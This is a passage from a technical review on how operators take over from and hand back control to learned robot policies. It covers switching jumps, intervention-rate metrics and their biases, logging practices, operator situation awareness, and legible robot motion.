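On Bread Clip, the average jump was 0.0438 with direct switching, 0.00623 with joint-change mapping and 0.000068 with optimised mapping. On Drill, optimised mapping reduced the average jump from 0.0275 to 0.000265, about the same as with Jacobian mapping. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while with optimised mapping the robot kept its grasp in nearly every takeover. The only failure with optimised mapping on Bread Clip came after the transfer, when the operator mishandled the object.

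According to its formula, joint-change mapping should produce no jump, but the researchers measured one. The operator's hand probably moves a little between the two control steps, and optimised mapping may suppress that movement because it penalises sudden changes.

The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues give no unit. If they used radians, the average jump for direct switching on Bread Clip was only 2.5° across all the joints combined, which seems too small to make a robot drop a tool. The figure may be this small because the hand covers a large difference over several control steps and the measure captures only the first.

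A measure based on a single step can miss unintended movement that is spread over many steps. Suppose a robot's finger has to move 0.6 radians to match the operator's, and the software spreads the movement evenly over two seconds at 30 steps per second. Each of the 60 steps then changes the command by only 0.01 radians. The measured jump falls by 98%, but the finger still moves the full 0.6 radians, perhaps away from the cup. Researchers could also report how far the robot moves in the first two seconds without the operator intending it.

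### Working after the transfer

To see how well operators could work once in control, Li and colleagues used the trials mentioned earlier, in which operators had control from the start. Each of the two operators did five trials with every method on each task.

| Method | Mean time to move the parts | Repeated grasps in ten trials | Mean time to pick up the drill | Trials in which the operator worked the trigger |
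|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.9 s | 8 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| Joint-change | 56.7 s | 9 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Jacobian | 68.0 s | 14 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Optimised | 42.8 s | 1 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

The two operators moved small parts faster with optimised mapping than with the direct method, and had to repeat one grasp instead of eight. Most of the time saved came from the slower operator.

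The result was reversed for the drill's trigger, which operators worked in all ten trials with the direct method but in only eight of ten with optimised mapping. Li and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the operator's finger movements and the robot's, which operators had to get used to without being able to feel the trigger. The difference could also be due to chance, since two failures in 20 trials would fall on the same method 47% of the time if both methods were equally reliable. Only two operators took part, so neither result shows how most people would perform.

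The size of the jump therefore seems to predict whether the robot keeps its grasp during the switch, but not how well the operator works afterwards. Compared with direct switching, joint-change mapping had a much smaller jump on Bread Clip and Jacobian mapping had a much smaller jump on Drill, but operators were slower with both methods in both tests of later work. Li and colleagues found that these two methods let errors build up during fast movements and left the robot's fingers in awkward positions. A researcher who chose by jump size alone could reject direct control for a method that makes the rest of the task harder.

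### Moving the controls to match the robot

Motorised controls avoid the lasting offset of relative mapping. In *I3L*, the operator guides the robot with leader arms, small arms whose joints correspond to the robot's. While the policy runs, motors hold the leader arms at the joint angles the policy commands. When the operator touches a grip, the motors stop holding that position and mostly support the arm's weight, so the operator can move it freely from there. This resembles the heater's remedy, except that here the manual control follows the automatic one. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) also sends joint positions to its leader arm while the policy runs, but it sends the robot's actual positions instead of the policy's targets.

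The operator can take over by touching the grip, without having to find a button, but a loose grip could return control to the policy mid-movement. *I3L* therefore keeps the operator in control for 0.5 seconds after the last touch on its single-arm robot and 0.3 seconds on its two-armed mobile robot. The parts for the leaders cost about $1,087 for the single-arm robot and $2,515 for the mobile one. A leader for fingers would be harder to build because it would have to move every joint of the operator's hand.

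The bolting robot described earlier needs no such motors, because it helps the operator line up a stylus with the tool before they take control. But lining up takes time, which an operator watching a cup tip over may not have.

Another option is to control speed instead of position. In the system of Moletta and colleagues, both the policy and the hand-held controller command how fast the robot's gripper moves and turns. The position of the operator's hand at takeover does not matter, because a still hand commands zero speed. But the command can still jump. If the policy is moving the cup at 10 centimetres per second and the operator takes over with a still hand, the commanded speed drops to zero at once and the liquid may slosh over the rim. Moletta and colleagues tested whether recordings of takeovers improved the policy, not how smooth the transfers were.

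### Blending and old plans

The two-second blend mentioned earlier runs on the mobile robot in *I3L*, even though that robot also has motorised leader arms:

$$a(t) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{2}\right)a_{\text{policy}} + \frac{t}{2}\,a_{\text{operator}}$$

Here *t* is the time in seconds since takeover. After half a second, the operator supplies only a quarter of the command. The blend may be useful because the leader arms match only the robot's arms. The operator drives the wheels with a joystick, which rests at zero even when the policy is driving at full speed, so an instant switch would stop the robot abruptly. The single-arm robot switches at once, which suits an emergency better but relies on the leader arm being in the right place.

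Leftover actions from an old plan can also cause a jolt, especially at hand-back. The policy on the single-arm robot carries out eight actions before planning again, which takes about 0.27 seconds at 30 actions per second. Each action specifies joint angles, not a change from the current ones. An operator might take over after the third action, move the cup ten centimetres to the left and hand back control. If the robot then carried out the remaining five actions, it would swing back towards its old path.

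This is why *I3L* discards unfinished plans at both switches. It also protects the operator's hand from a jolt by setting the motors' target to the leader arm's current position before they re-engage, so the arm does not pull towards an outdated position.

### A smooth transfer into a bad state

Bumpless transfer works best when the machine is already steady. The heater notes list this as a condition, and Herbst assumes the machine has settled at its target before the switch. Takeovers from a learned policy often happen when the machine is unsteady, because the operator steps in when something is going wrong.

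*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and intervened when they chose. To judge how well the task was going, the researchers trained a separate policy and used its estimate of the chance of success from each state. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened, but in the steps before a takeover, the estimate had usually stopped rising or begun to fall.

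People tended to take over after the task had stalled, and their corrections did not consistently raise the estimate. Their actions also scored worse than those in ordinary demonstrations. Difficult states may explain part of this, but people may also have been trying a different solution from the one the reference policy had learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

A jolt at the handover makes it harder for the operator to take over. But a bad state limits any operator, whether already controlling the robot or just taking over, so even a handover with no jolt can't save a cup that has already tipped too far.

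Li and colleagues' jump test is little evidence about such cases, because the operator set up a stable grasp before each trial and then took over three times as part of the procedure. A harder test would start when the object is already slipping from the policy's grasp. Small jumps might matter more there because a loose grasp leaves less room for error, or less because the object would fall anyway.

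## What do counts of human interventions in robot learning show?

Robot-learning researchers usually report how often a person had to step in. This count is easy to collect because the software already records who is in control at each step, and it tracks the demand on the operator's time. It measures how much help a policy received with a particular operator, interface and switching rule, but not how easy it was to take over. To measure that, researchers have to fix the moment of takeover in advance or draw it at random, instead of letting the operator choose it.

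### How researchers count interventions

Suppose a robot attempts a task *n* times. Attempt *i*, or episode *i*, lasts $T_i$ time steps, and the operator is in control for $u_i$ of them. Researchers calculate the intervention rate either by step or by episode:

$$\text{rate by step} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\qquad \text{rate by episode} = \frac{\text{number of episodes with } u_i > 0}{n}$$

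The share of steps the operator controls can differ widely from the share of episodes in which the operator intervenes. Suppose four episodes last 100 steps each and a fifth lasts 400. If the operator controls 50 steps of one short episode and 10 steps of the long one, the rate by step is 60/800, or 7.5%, while the rate by episode is 2/5, or 40%.

A policy changes as it trains, so Yin and colleagues report a rolling intervention fraction, which is the rate by step over the latest five episodes:

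$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} T_i}$$

Counting steps keeps a brief tap on the takeover pedal from weighing as much as a long rescue.

Frequent switching is a burden even when each intervention is short. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the operator as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where *C* is the number of control switches in either direction, *D* is the number of steps in which the operator acts, and *L* is the time one switch takes. An operator who takes over ten times for two steps each makes 20 switches, so the burden is 20*L* + 20. Taking over twice for ten steps each costs only 4*L* + 20. If a switch takes as long as five steps, the burdens are 120 and 40.

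*L* includes the time the operator needs to stop other work, take the controls and understand the situation, so it combines much of what makes a takeover easy or hard into one number. The formula uses the same *L* for every switch, although an operator needs less time to understand the situation when a cup is standing on a counter than when it is tipping over.

For groups of robots, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a measure called return on human effort. With *M* operators and *N* robots, it is the expected value of

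$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}$$

Adding 1 to the number of steps operators spend helping prevents division by zero when nobody helps. If two operators supervise ten robots, the robots earn 100 points, and the operators spend 399 steps helping, the result is 0.2 × 100/400 = 0.05. Unlike an intervention rate, this measure includes how well the task went, but it combines the points the policy earned alone with those it earned with the operators' help.

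### From human experts to automated helpers

Interest in counting interventions grew out of a training problem. In DAgger, an early method, an expert labeled the right action in situations the policy had reached, but did not have full control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that withholding full control was less safe and produced worse labels, because people judge their own actions poorly when the machine does not respond to them directly. In their method, the expert takes control and the policy learns from what the expert does, but the expert has to watch the whole time.

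Later methods let the robot ask for help, and researchers then tried to make it ask less often. LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often on average than its predecessor, SafeDAgger, in three simulated tasks, with a trained program standing in for the human. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) let the supervisor set a budget, such as requests in about 1% of time steps. Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, and 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide when to step in.

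Recent papers tend to present a falling intervention rate as a main result. In Yu, Lv and colleagues' *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for the earlier method Sirius. Yin and colleagues penalised their policy for entering states in which a learned model predicted that the operator would take over. On a drawer-pulling task, the final rolling intervention fraction was 0.018, compared with 0.113 for a version without that model.

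*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL, a method in which a robot learns by trial and reward while a person corrects it. It adds a program that detects stalled progress and steers the robot back to a promising state. The human intervention rate fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of steps, and success rose from 81% to 88%. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the human rate was 0.77%, because two automated helpers did most of the intervening. That figure measures how much work remains for people and leaves out the help the learned policy received from software.

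### Why a low rate does not show an easy takeover

A policy that rarely needs help can still leave the robot in a state the operator can't recover from each time it does. Suppose policy A needs help in 2 of 100 episodes and the operator rescues neither, while policy B needs help in 20 of 100 and the operator rescues 19. If every other episode succeeds, A fails twice and B fails once. A has the lower intervention rate, but B is far easier to take over from and completes more tasks.

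The rate by step exaggerates the difference between A and B, because operators give up quickly on hopeless states. If each episode lasts 200 steps, and the operator spends 10 steps on each hopeless state and 40 on each of B's takeovers, the rates are 0.1% for A and 4% for B.

Hopeless states do occur in practice. Yu and colleagues describe a robot that tips over a cup of marbles, so that nobody can finish the task, and a mug that falls on its side, which is difficult even for a human operator to recover from. Their system therefore returns the robot to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. This let the operator start from a state where the task was possible, but it also raised the first-round intervention rate, which would look like a disadvantage if considered alone.

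Averaging interventions over successful episodes only can hide failed rescues entirely. Hoque and colleagues did this in the ThriftyDAgger experiments because failed episodes run to the time limit and would distort the step counts. Policy A would score zero by this method, since both of its takeovers ended in failure. One variant of ThriftyDAgger, which ignored whether a situation was unfamiliar, averaged 0.33 interventions per successful episode and succeeded in 12 of 20 episodes with human help available. When people decided for themselves when to step in, they averaged 1.15 interventions per successful episode and succeeded in all 20. The variant's count was probably low because it failed to request help when it was needed, though the policies also differed, since each method had trained its own.

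People also intervene less when stepping in is laborious. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the probability that a person intervenes as

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\text{value of own action} - \text{expected value of robot's action} - c)$$

where *c* is the effort of intervening and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is better by 1, the probability is 84% when *c* is 0, 50% when *c* is 1 and 16% when *c* is 2. A clumsy interface could therefore produce an impressively low intervention rate with no change in the policy. Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can likewise reduce interventions at the expense of safety or task completion.

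A high intervention rate can accompany successful rescues. Late in one HIL-SERL run in *Mulligan* (2026), the operator took over in 85% to 96% of episodes. With that help, success during training rose to 95%, but the policy alone scored only 2% in its final evaluation. The operator could evidently finish most episodes, but this is weak evidence that taking over was easy, because an operator who steps in early takes over after the policy has done little and does most of the task by remote control.

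Intervention rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the method is the same. Deng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard, with the same model of robot arm and the same hand controller. Success was 85% in both papers, but the intervention rate was 30.5% in one and 63.1% in the other. Differences in the operators' habits or the details of the set-up could explain the gap.

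### When people step in, and how well they do

Teegavarapu and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on the interventions behind these counts. People in their study tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled. All eight participants knew how to operate robots remotely, and their 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

To judge the corrections, the researchers used the separately trained reference policy to estimate the value of the person's action and the robot's. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The figure would be about 50% if people and robot were equally good, so at the low end the corrections were hardly better than the actions they replaced.

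A single action may be part of a longer plan, so the researchers also scored whole interventions:

$$\text{progress per step} = \frac{d_{\text{start}} - d_{\text{end}}}{k}$$

Here *d* is the estimated number of steps the reference policy would need to finish the task, and *k* is the length of the intervention. An operator who starts 50 steps from the goal and is 40 steps away after 20 steps scores 0.5. If the operator is 55 steps away instead, the score is −0.25. In 30.1% of interventions, the score was negative, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. In 83.0%, the score was below 1, which is the reference policy's pace. Slow progress can still be an improvement, since the robot had usually stalled.

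The difficult states, the unfamiliar plans and the disruption of taking over could each lower a score. The study did not compare these operators with ones who were already in control in the same states, so its figures don't show how much of the effect comes from taking over. The interface also let people move the gripper and open or close it, but not rotate it freely.

Stalled progress predicts the timing of interventions only roughly. A model based on it identified 60.6% of the moments at which people intervened in data it had not seen, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on bad actions did worse, at 44.9% and 11.4%. The difference matters because many researchers test their methods with simulated operators. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six training methods by final success, using the stalled-progress model as the operator gave the same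 order as using four people, while the other simulated operators gave different orders.

### Handing control back

The number of interventions also depends on how the system decides to return control. A system might give the operator control when its alarm score rises above 0.50 and return control to the policy when the score falls below 0.50. If the score then moves from 0.52 to 0.49 to 0.51, control passes to the operator, back to the policy and to the operator again, although the situation has barely changed.

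With two thresholds, the system might call the operator at 0.50 but return control only when the score drops below 0.30. A small rise after the hand-back, say from 0.29 to 0.35, then does not trigger another call. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. LazyDAgger has such a gap, and once the operator is in control, it also replaces the predicted difference between the policy's and the operator's actions with the actual difference, because the software can then observe both.

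*AutoIntervene* compares the policy's next planned movements with a memory of successful attempts. One score measures how closely the camera images match the memory, and another measures how far the planned movements differ from those recorded in similar scenes. While the operator controls the robot, the policy keeps planning without moving it, so the software can check whether the policy's plans have become sensible again.

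The researchers set the thresholds using successful demonstrations that they had kept out of training. The system counts a plan as unsupported if either its image match or its movement difference falls in the worst 5% of those demonstrations' scores. To regain control, the policy must stay out of the worst 30% on both measures. The system switches control only after two consecutive results in favour of switching, so one noisy reading cannot trigger a switch.

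While the policy is in control, the software searches only the part of its memory near the current stage of the task, because similar-looking scenes at other stages may require different movements. Before control returns to the policy, the software searches the whole memory, since the operator may have completed or undone a stage.

The researchers tested the switching by moving a box 5 centimetres while the robot was trying to open its lid. In ten such runs, AutoIntervene called the operator after every failed grasp and returned control after every recovery. It did not interrupt any of ten normal runs. RND-DAgger, which uses a single threshold, detected 80% of the failures, but only 16% of its switches to the operator were valid, and it interrupted 90% of the normal runs. Making RND-DAgger wait longer before returning control did not raise the share of valid switches.

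These percentages imply that, with the same policy and disturbance, RND-DAgger switched to the operator about 50 times in ten runs, while AutoIntervene switched ten times. A count of interventions would therefore have suggested that the policy needed help five times as often under RND-DAgger. The test covered only one task and one kind of disturbance, so AutoIntervene's perfect score may not carry over to others.

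Before returning control to the policy, the system has to check the planned movements as well as whether the scene looks right. When the researchers removed the check on planned movements, the system made only 56% of the correct hand-backs, because the images could match before the policy was ready to act correctly. *AutoIntervene* reports that people, by contrast, may keep control after the problem is over. Over two rounds of training on seven tasks, operators who switched manually spent an average of 179.9 seconds in control per task, compared with 122.9 seconds under automatic switching.

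### Why success after takeover can mislead

Reporting how often the task succeeds after an intervention improves on counting interventions, but this success rate depends on both the quality of the policy and the operator's timing. Operators usually step in when the task already seems to be going badly.

Suppose two policies each run 100 episodes, and halfway through, every episode is in either a sound state or a damaged one. An operator who takes over at that point succeeds 95% of the time from a sound state and 40% of the time from a damaged one. If 80 of policy B's episodes are in a sound state, compared with 60 of policy A's, policy B is easier to take over from.

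| Who is handed over | Success after takeover, policy A | Success after takeover, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Late operator: damaged states only | 40% | 40% |
| Early operator: damaged states and 20 sound ones | 58% | 68% |
| Random handover: every state equally likely | 73% | 84% |

The late operator finds no difference between the policies. If an early operator supervises A and a late one supervises B, A appears better, at 58% to 40%. Random handover ranks the policies correctly because the state doesn't affect whether a takeover happens.

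Yin and colleagues had their operator take over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, and hand back control once the danger had passed. A strict rule like this makes two policies' intervention rates more comparable, but every takeover still begins when the robot is close to failing. The researchers measured the policy's own success separately, with the takeover pedal switched off.

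Fixing the handover points in advance also prevents the operator from choosing when to take over. In the pen-spinning test described earlier, *RoboPSer* gave both operators the same six failures. Prepared corrections handled any earlier failures, so each attempt tested only the chosen one. This made the operators' results comparable, but the results applied only to those six failures, not to the policy's typical states. Researchers have also used random handovers in chess and fixed handoff points in coding tasks.

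When handovers are scheduled at random times, the policy may fail before the operator takes over. For example, it may drop the cup after five seconds when the handover was due after ten. Leaving out such episodes would favour a policy that fails early, so they have to be counted as failures or reported separately. Most random handovers also happen in ordinary states, so there are few examples from difficult ones.

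Researchers can sample difficult states more often and correct for it afterwards. Suppose the system hands over policy A's sound states with a probability of 10% and its damaged states with a probability of 50%. It would produce about 6 takeovers from sound states and 20 from damaged ones, with an average success of 53%. If each sound case counts ten times and each damaged case twice, the result is

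$$\frac{10 \times 6 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 20 \times 0.40}{10 \times 6 + 2 \times 20} = \frac{57 + 16}{100} = 73\%$$

which matches the random handover in the table. This works only if the system records the probability of each handover and every kind of state has some chance of selection.

Random handovers cannot show whether operators notice problems, so studies also need takeovers that operators start themselves. Random handovers also don't show what the policy would have done without the operator. Lin and colleagues regularly run their policy for a period without automated help to find out how capable it has become. In a simulator, researchers can go further by restoring the state at each takeover and letting the policy continue from there.

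### What an intervention log should contain

Much of this analysis is impossible if the log contains only the number of takeovers. The following fields would let other researchers recalculate the statistics above and look for bias.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Every episode, including those without a takeover, with its length and outcome | To calculate rates and find failures that nobody noticed |
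| Policy version, operator, interface and switching rule | To compare like with like |
| Who or what started each switch, and the probability of any random handover | To correct for the choice of handover points |
| Times of the request, the switch, the first deliberate input and the hand-back | To calculate takeover time and burden |
| Camera images, robot pose and object positions before and at the takeover, or a saved simulator state | To judge how bad the state was, or start another operator from it |
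| The policy's planned action and the operator's input at every step | To compare the two and judge when a hand-back was possible |
| The command the robot actually carried out | To detect blending and interface faults |
| Automated help and physical resets by people | To avoid mistaking them for the policy's own work |

At every step, Korkmaz and Bıyık record the state, the robot's action, the person's action if there was one, and the next state. They keep the steps without an intervention because a person's decision not to intervene suggests the robot was doing well enough.

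Recording the operator's input separately from the executed command would help catch faults like one in *Mulligan*. The hand controller's gripper setting carried over from one takeover to the next, and the software copied it into the operator's first action. The gripper could then open or close at the start of a takeover without the operator intending it. In a log of executed commands alone, this would look like the operator's mistake.

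An episode with a takeover should count as assisted even if the policy finishes the task after the operator returns control. Otherwise, a success would be attributed to the policy alone even if the operator had controlled the robot for half the episode.

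## Does the operator know what the policy is doing when they step in?

An operator who steps in needs to know the state of the task and what the policy was going to do next. In the kitchen example, the state includes how far the cup has tilted and how close the arm is to the counter. The policy might be moving to put the cup on the tray or to empty it into the sink. An operator may see exactly how far the cup has tilted without realising that the policy is about to pour.

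Driving researchers have mostly studied whether drivers know the state of the road. This knowledge seems to speed up drivers' first reactions more than it improves their driving. Roboticists have shown that a robot can move in ways that reveal its goal sooner, but the most direct test found no evidence that such motion helps people correct the robot earlier or more accurately.

### Measuring awareness of the task

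Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowledge of the task's state. A widely used model by Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, an operator watching a robot carry a cup of coffee perceives that the cup is tilting, understands that the gripper is slipping, and predicts that the coffee will spill in about a second.

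The best-known test is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), which *Cognitive States Matter* describes. The experimenter pauses a simulation at a random moment, blanks the display and asks questions about all three levels. For the cup, these might be which way it was tilting, why, and what would have happened next. The score is the percentage of answers that match the true state of the simulation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should have clear right answers, and asking them at random times detects differences better than saving them for the end.

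SAGAT works only in simulators, and *Measuring Driver Perception* points out that it tests what people remember, not what they were aware of. A driver may steer around a car without consciously noticing it and then fail a question about it. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* objects that the questions also reflect the researchers' idea of what a driver ought to know. In takeover studies, pausing to ask questions interrupts the takeover, so a single run can't measure both awareness at that moment and an undisturbed recovery. Asking questions while the task continues avoids the memory problem but distracts the operator.

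Eye tracking does not interrupt anyone. Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, measured how evenly drivers spread their gaze over six areas during a simulated takeover. The usual formula for gaze entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time spent looking at area *i*. A driver who stares at one area scores 0, one who divides their time equally between two scores 1, and one who divides it equally among all six scores about 2.6. Drivers with higher SAGAT scores spread their gaze more widely, but the two measures had a linear relationship only after the driver had noticed the hazard. Gaze entropy therefore says little about awareness at the moment of the takeover request. It also shows only where people look, and a driver can look at a mirror without taking in what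 it shows.

Questionnaires are the easiest method to use. They ask people to rate how well they understood the situation or how much attention they had to spare. However, people can't report what they missed, so a driver who never saw a motorcycle may still rate their understanding highly.

### Does awareness improve the takeover?

*Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) systematically reviews 34 empirical studies and identifies 23 factors that influence driver awareness. It sorts them into four groups: the task and the automated system, the traffic situation, the individual driver, and what the driver was doing before the takeover. Knowing these factors is useful only if greater awareness improves takeovers.

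*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared the roles of awareness and spare capacity, which is how capable a driver feels minus how demanding the task seems. Three of these researchers also wrote the review of time budgets discussed earlier. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove at up to 100 kilometres per hour. Seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead, the car asked them to take over and change lanes. Each driver did this nine times, with varying amounts of traffic and memory-task difficulty, and 466 of the takeovers were usable. The researchers measured awareness and spare capacity with eye tracking and with a questionnaire after each takeover.

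They then trained a model to predict each driver's performance from basic characteristics such as age, experience and driving style. Next, they added the measures of awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the prediction error fell.

| What the model predicted | Fall in error from adding awareness | Fall in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
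| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Sharpest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7% (not significant) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 3.0% (not significant) |

Awareness helped predict reflexes, such as looking up and pressing the button. Spare capacity better predicted the first deliberate input and how smoothly people drove afterwards. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply.

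The study doesn't show that spare capacity caused the smoother driving. Drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, so a driver who had just braked hard may have given a low rating because of it. The measures of awareness and spare capacity also overlap, because the awareness questionnaire asked about spare attention. And drivers' own reports of how alert they had been best predicted how quickly they pressed the button, but being alert is not the same as knowing where the other cars were.

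In Liang and colleagues' study, drivers who checked their side mirrors more often and for longer made sharper movements, and the team interprets the extra checking as a sign of low spare capacity. Ding's team, however, found that drivers who spread their gaze more widely were more aware. Frequent mirror checks in eye-tracking data could therefore mean that a driver is either well informed or struggling.

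Earlier studies differ on how much awareness matters. Agrawal and Peeta found that awareness before a takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress reduced that quality. Two other studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that more aware drivers took over more safely. A robot operator may likewise see that the cup is tipping but be too mentally loaded to level it smoothly, so researchers should measure mental load as well as awareness.

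### Reading the policy's intention from its motion

Knowing the policy's plan helps the operator mainly when deciding whether to step in and when handing control back, because the plan no longer moves the arm once the operator has full control. A robot could display its goal on a screen, but its movements can also reveal it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties of motion that people often confuse. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. They compare legible motion to the clear handwriting we use for other people, and predictable motion to our usual scrawl in a diary.

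Suppose two cups stand on a counter 40 centimetres in front of a robot's gripper, one 6 centimetres to the left and the other 6 centimetres to the right. If the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, the predictable motion is a straight line to it, but straight lines to the two cups look much the same at first. The robot can make its goal clearer by moving right first and then straight ahead.

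To calculate how much clearer, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. A goal becomes less likely if the robot's path so far would be a detour on the way there. Their full model considers every route the robot might still take, but a common simplification uses only the shortest one:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\, e^{-(\text{distance travelled}\, +\, \text{distance from here to } G\, -\, \text{distance from start to } G)}$$

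$P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought goal *G* was before the robot moved. The expression in brackets is the length of the detour in centimetres.

After moving 10 centimetres forward on the straight path, the gripper is 30.3 centimetres from the right cup and 30.9 from the left. The two cups were equally far away at the start, so only the difference between these distances matters, which is 0.59 centimetres before rounding. If the observer initially thought both cups equally likely, the probability that the gripper is heading for the right cup is $1/(1 + e^{-0.59})$, or 64%. On the exaggerated path, the gripper is already directly in front of the right cup, 30 centimetres from it and 32.3 from the left one, so the probability is 91%.

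| Distance moved forward | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 64% | 91% |
| 20 cm | 85% | 97% |
| 30 cm | 99% | Over 99% |

The legibility score is a weighted average of these probabilities:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

where $G^*$ is the robot's actual goal and $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments, since an early clue is more useful. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the readings at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, the straight path scores 0.77 and the exaggerated path 0.94. The exaggerated path is 41.7 centimetres long instead of 40.4, so the extra clarity costs about 3% in distance.

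A robot that maximises this score alone may exaggerate its motion too much. The model considers only two goals, so swinging further to the right keeps making the right-hand cup more probable, but a person watching might conclude that the robot is reaching for something else or has broken down. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggeration helped people identify the goal only up to a point, beyond which they became less confident. The researchers therefore limit how far the motion may depart from what an observer would expect.

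### Legible motion from learned policies

The observer model above relies on a researcher's guess about what people expect. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose training a neural network on people's guesses instead. People would watch a robot move and say which object they think it will pick up, and the network would learn which movements suggest which goals. In tests, the network kept working when the number and positions of the objects changed. However, the researchers trained it on scores from existing hand-designed models instead of people's guesses. They therefore showed that it could copy those models, but not that it was better at predicting what people expect.

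*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that switches between legible and efficient motion. A diffusion policy starts with random movements and refines them step by step into a usable path. The researchers trained one on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and added two small networks that adjust its movements. One network was trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the software checks whether another object lies in an oval region around the robot's route to the target. It uses the legible style if there is one and the efficient style otherwise.

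When a robot arm had to reach one of two easily confused blocks, the legible style raised the score for staying away from the wrong block from 0.52 to 0.70 but lowered the efficiency score from 0.67 to 0.43. An earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, scored 0.89 for staying away from the wrong block but only 0.13 for efficiency. When the blocks were easy to tell apart, the new policy scored 0.80 for efficiency, compared with 0.65 for the original. The researchers scaled these scores to their training data, so they don't convert directly to centimetres. The robot reached its target at least 98% of the time with every method, but no one has yet tested whether people find the movements clearer.

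Real kitchens are also more cluttered than most experiments. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robots reach for one of five neatly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The robot stopped partway, and people guessed its target. Their guesses were significantly further from the right object in the crowded scene with both motion planners tested. The planners performed about equally well with five objects, but one was clearly better with 20, so a test with two cups may not show which method would work on a crowded counter.

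### Does a faster guess lead to a better takeover?

Most legibility studies stop once people have guessed the robot's goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that more predictable and legible motion improved performance on a physical collaborative task and increased people's trust in the robot. This is evidence that legibility helps people work alongside a robot, but it doesn't show whether legibility helps them take control of one.

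*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer. A robot arm picked up coloured shapes and tried to place each one in the hole of the same colour. If people thought it was about to make a mistake, they could push the arm towards the correct hole. Once they let go, the robot continued to the nearest hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, the robot followed fixed paths and everyone received the full payment.

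Each of the 60 participants supervised 64 attempts. The researchers varied two things:

- **Competency:** Without help, the robot would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of attempts. In half of its planned failures, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour. In the other half, it would have missed the holes and put the shape down near the correct one.
- **Motion:** The robot took a direct path, exaggerated its movement to reveal its goal, or hid its goal by first heading towards another one.

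This made six conditions, with ten people in each. The researchers expected legible motion to make corrections earlier and more accurate, but found no evidence of either. With the competent robot, people made their first correction after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was direct. With the incompetent robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Legibility also had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or corrected the robot unnecessarily.

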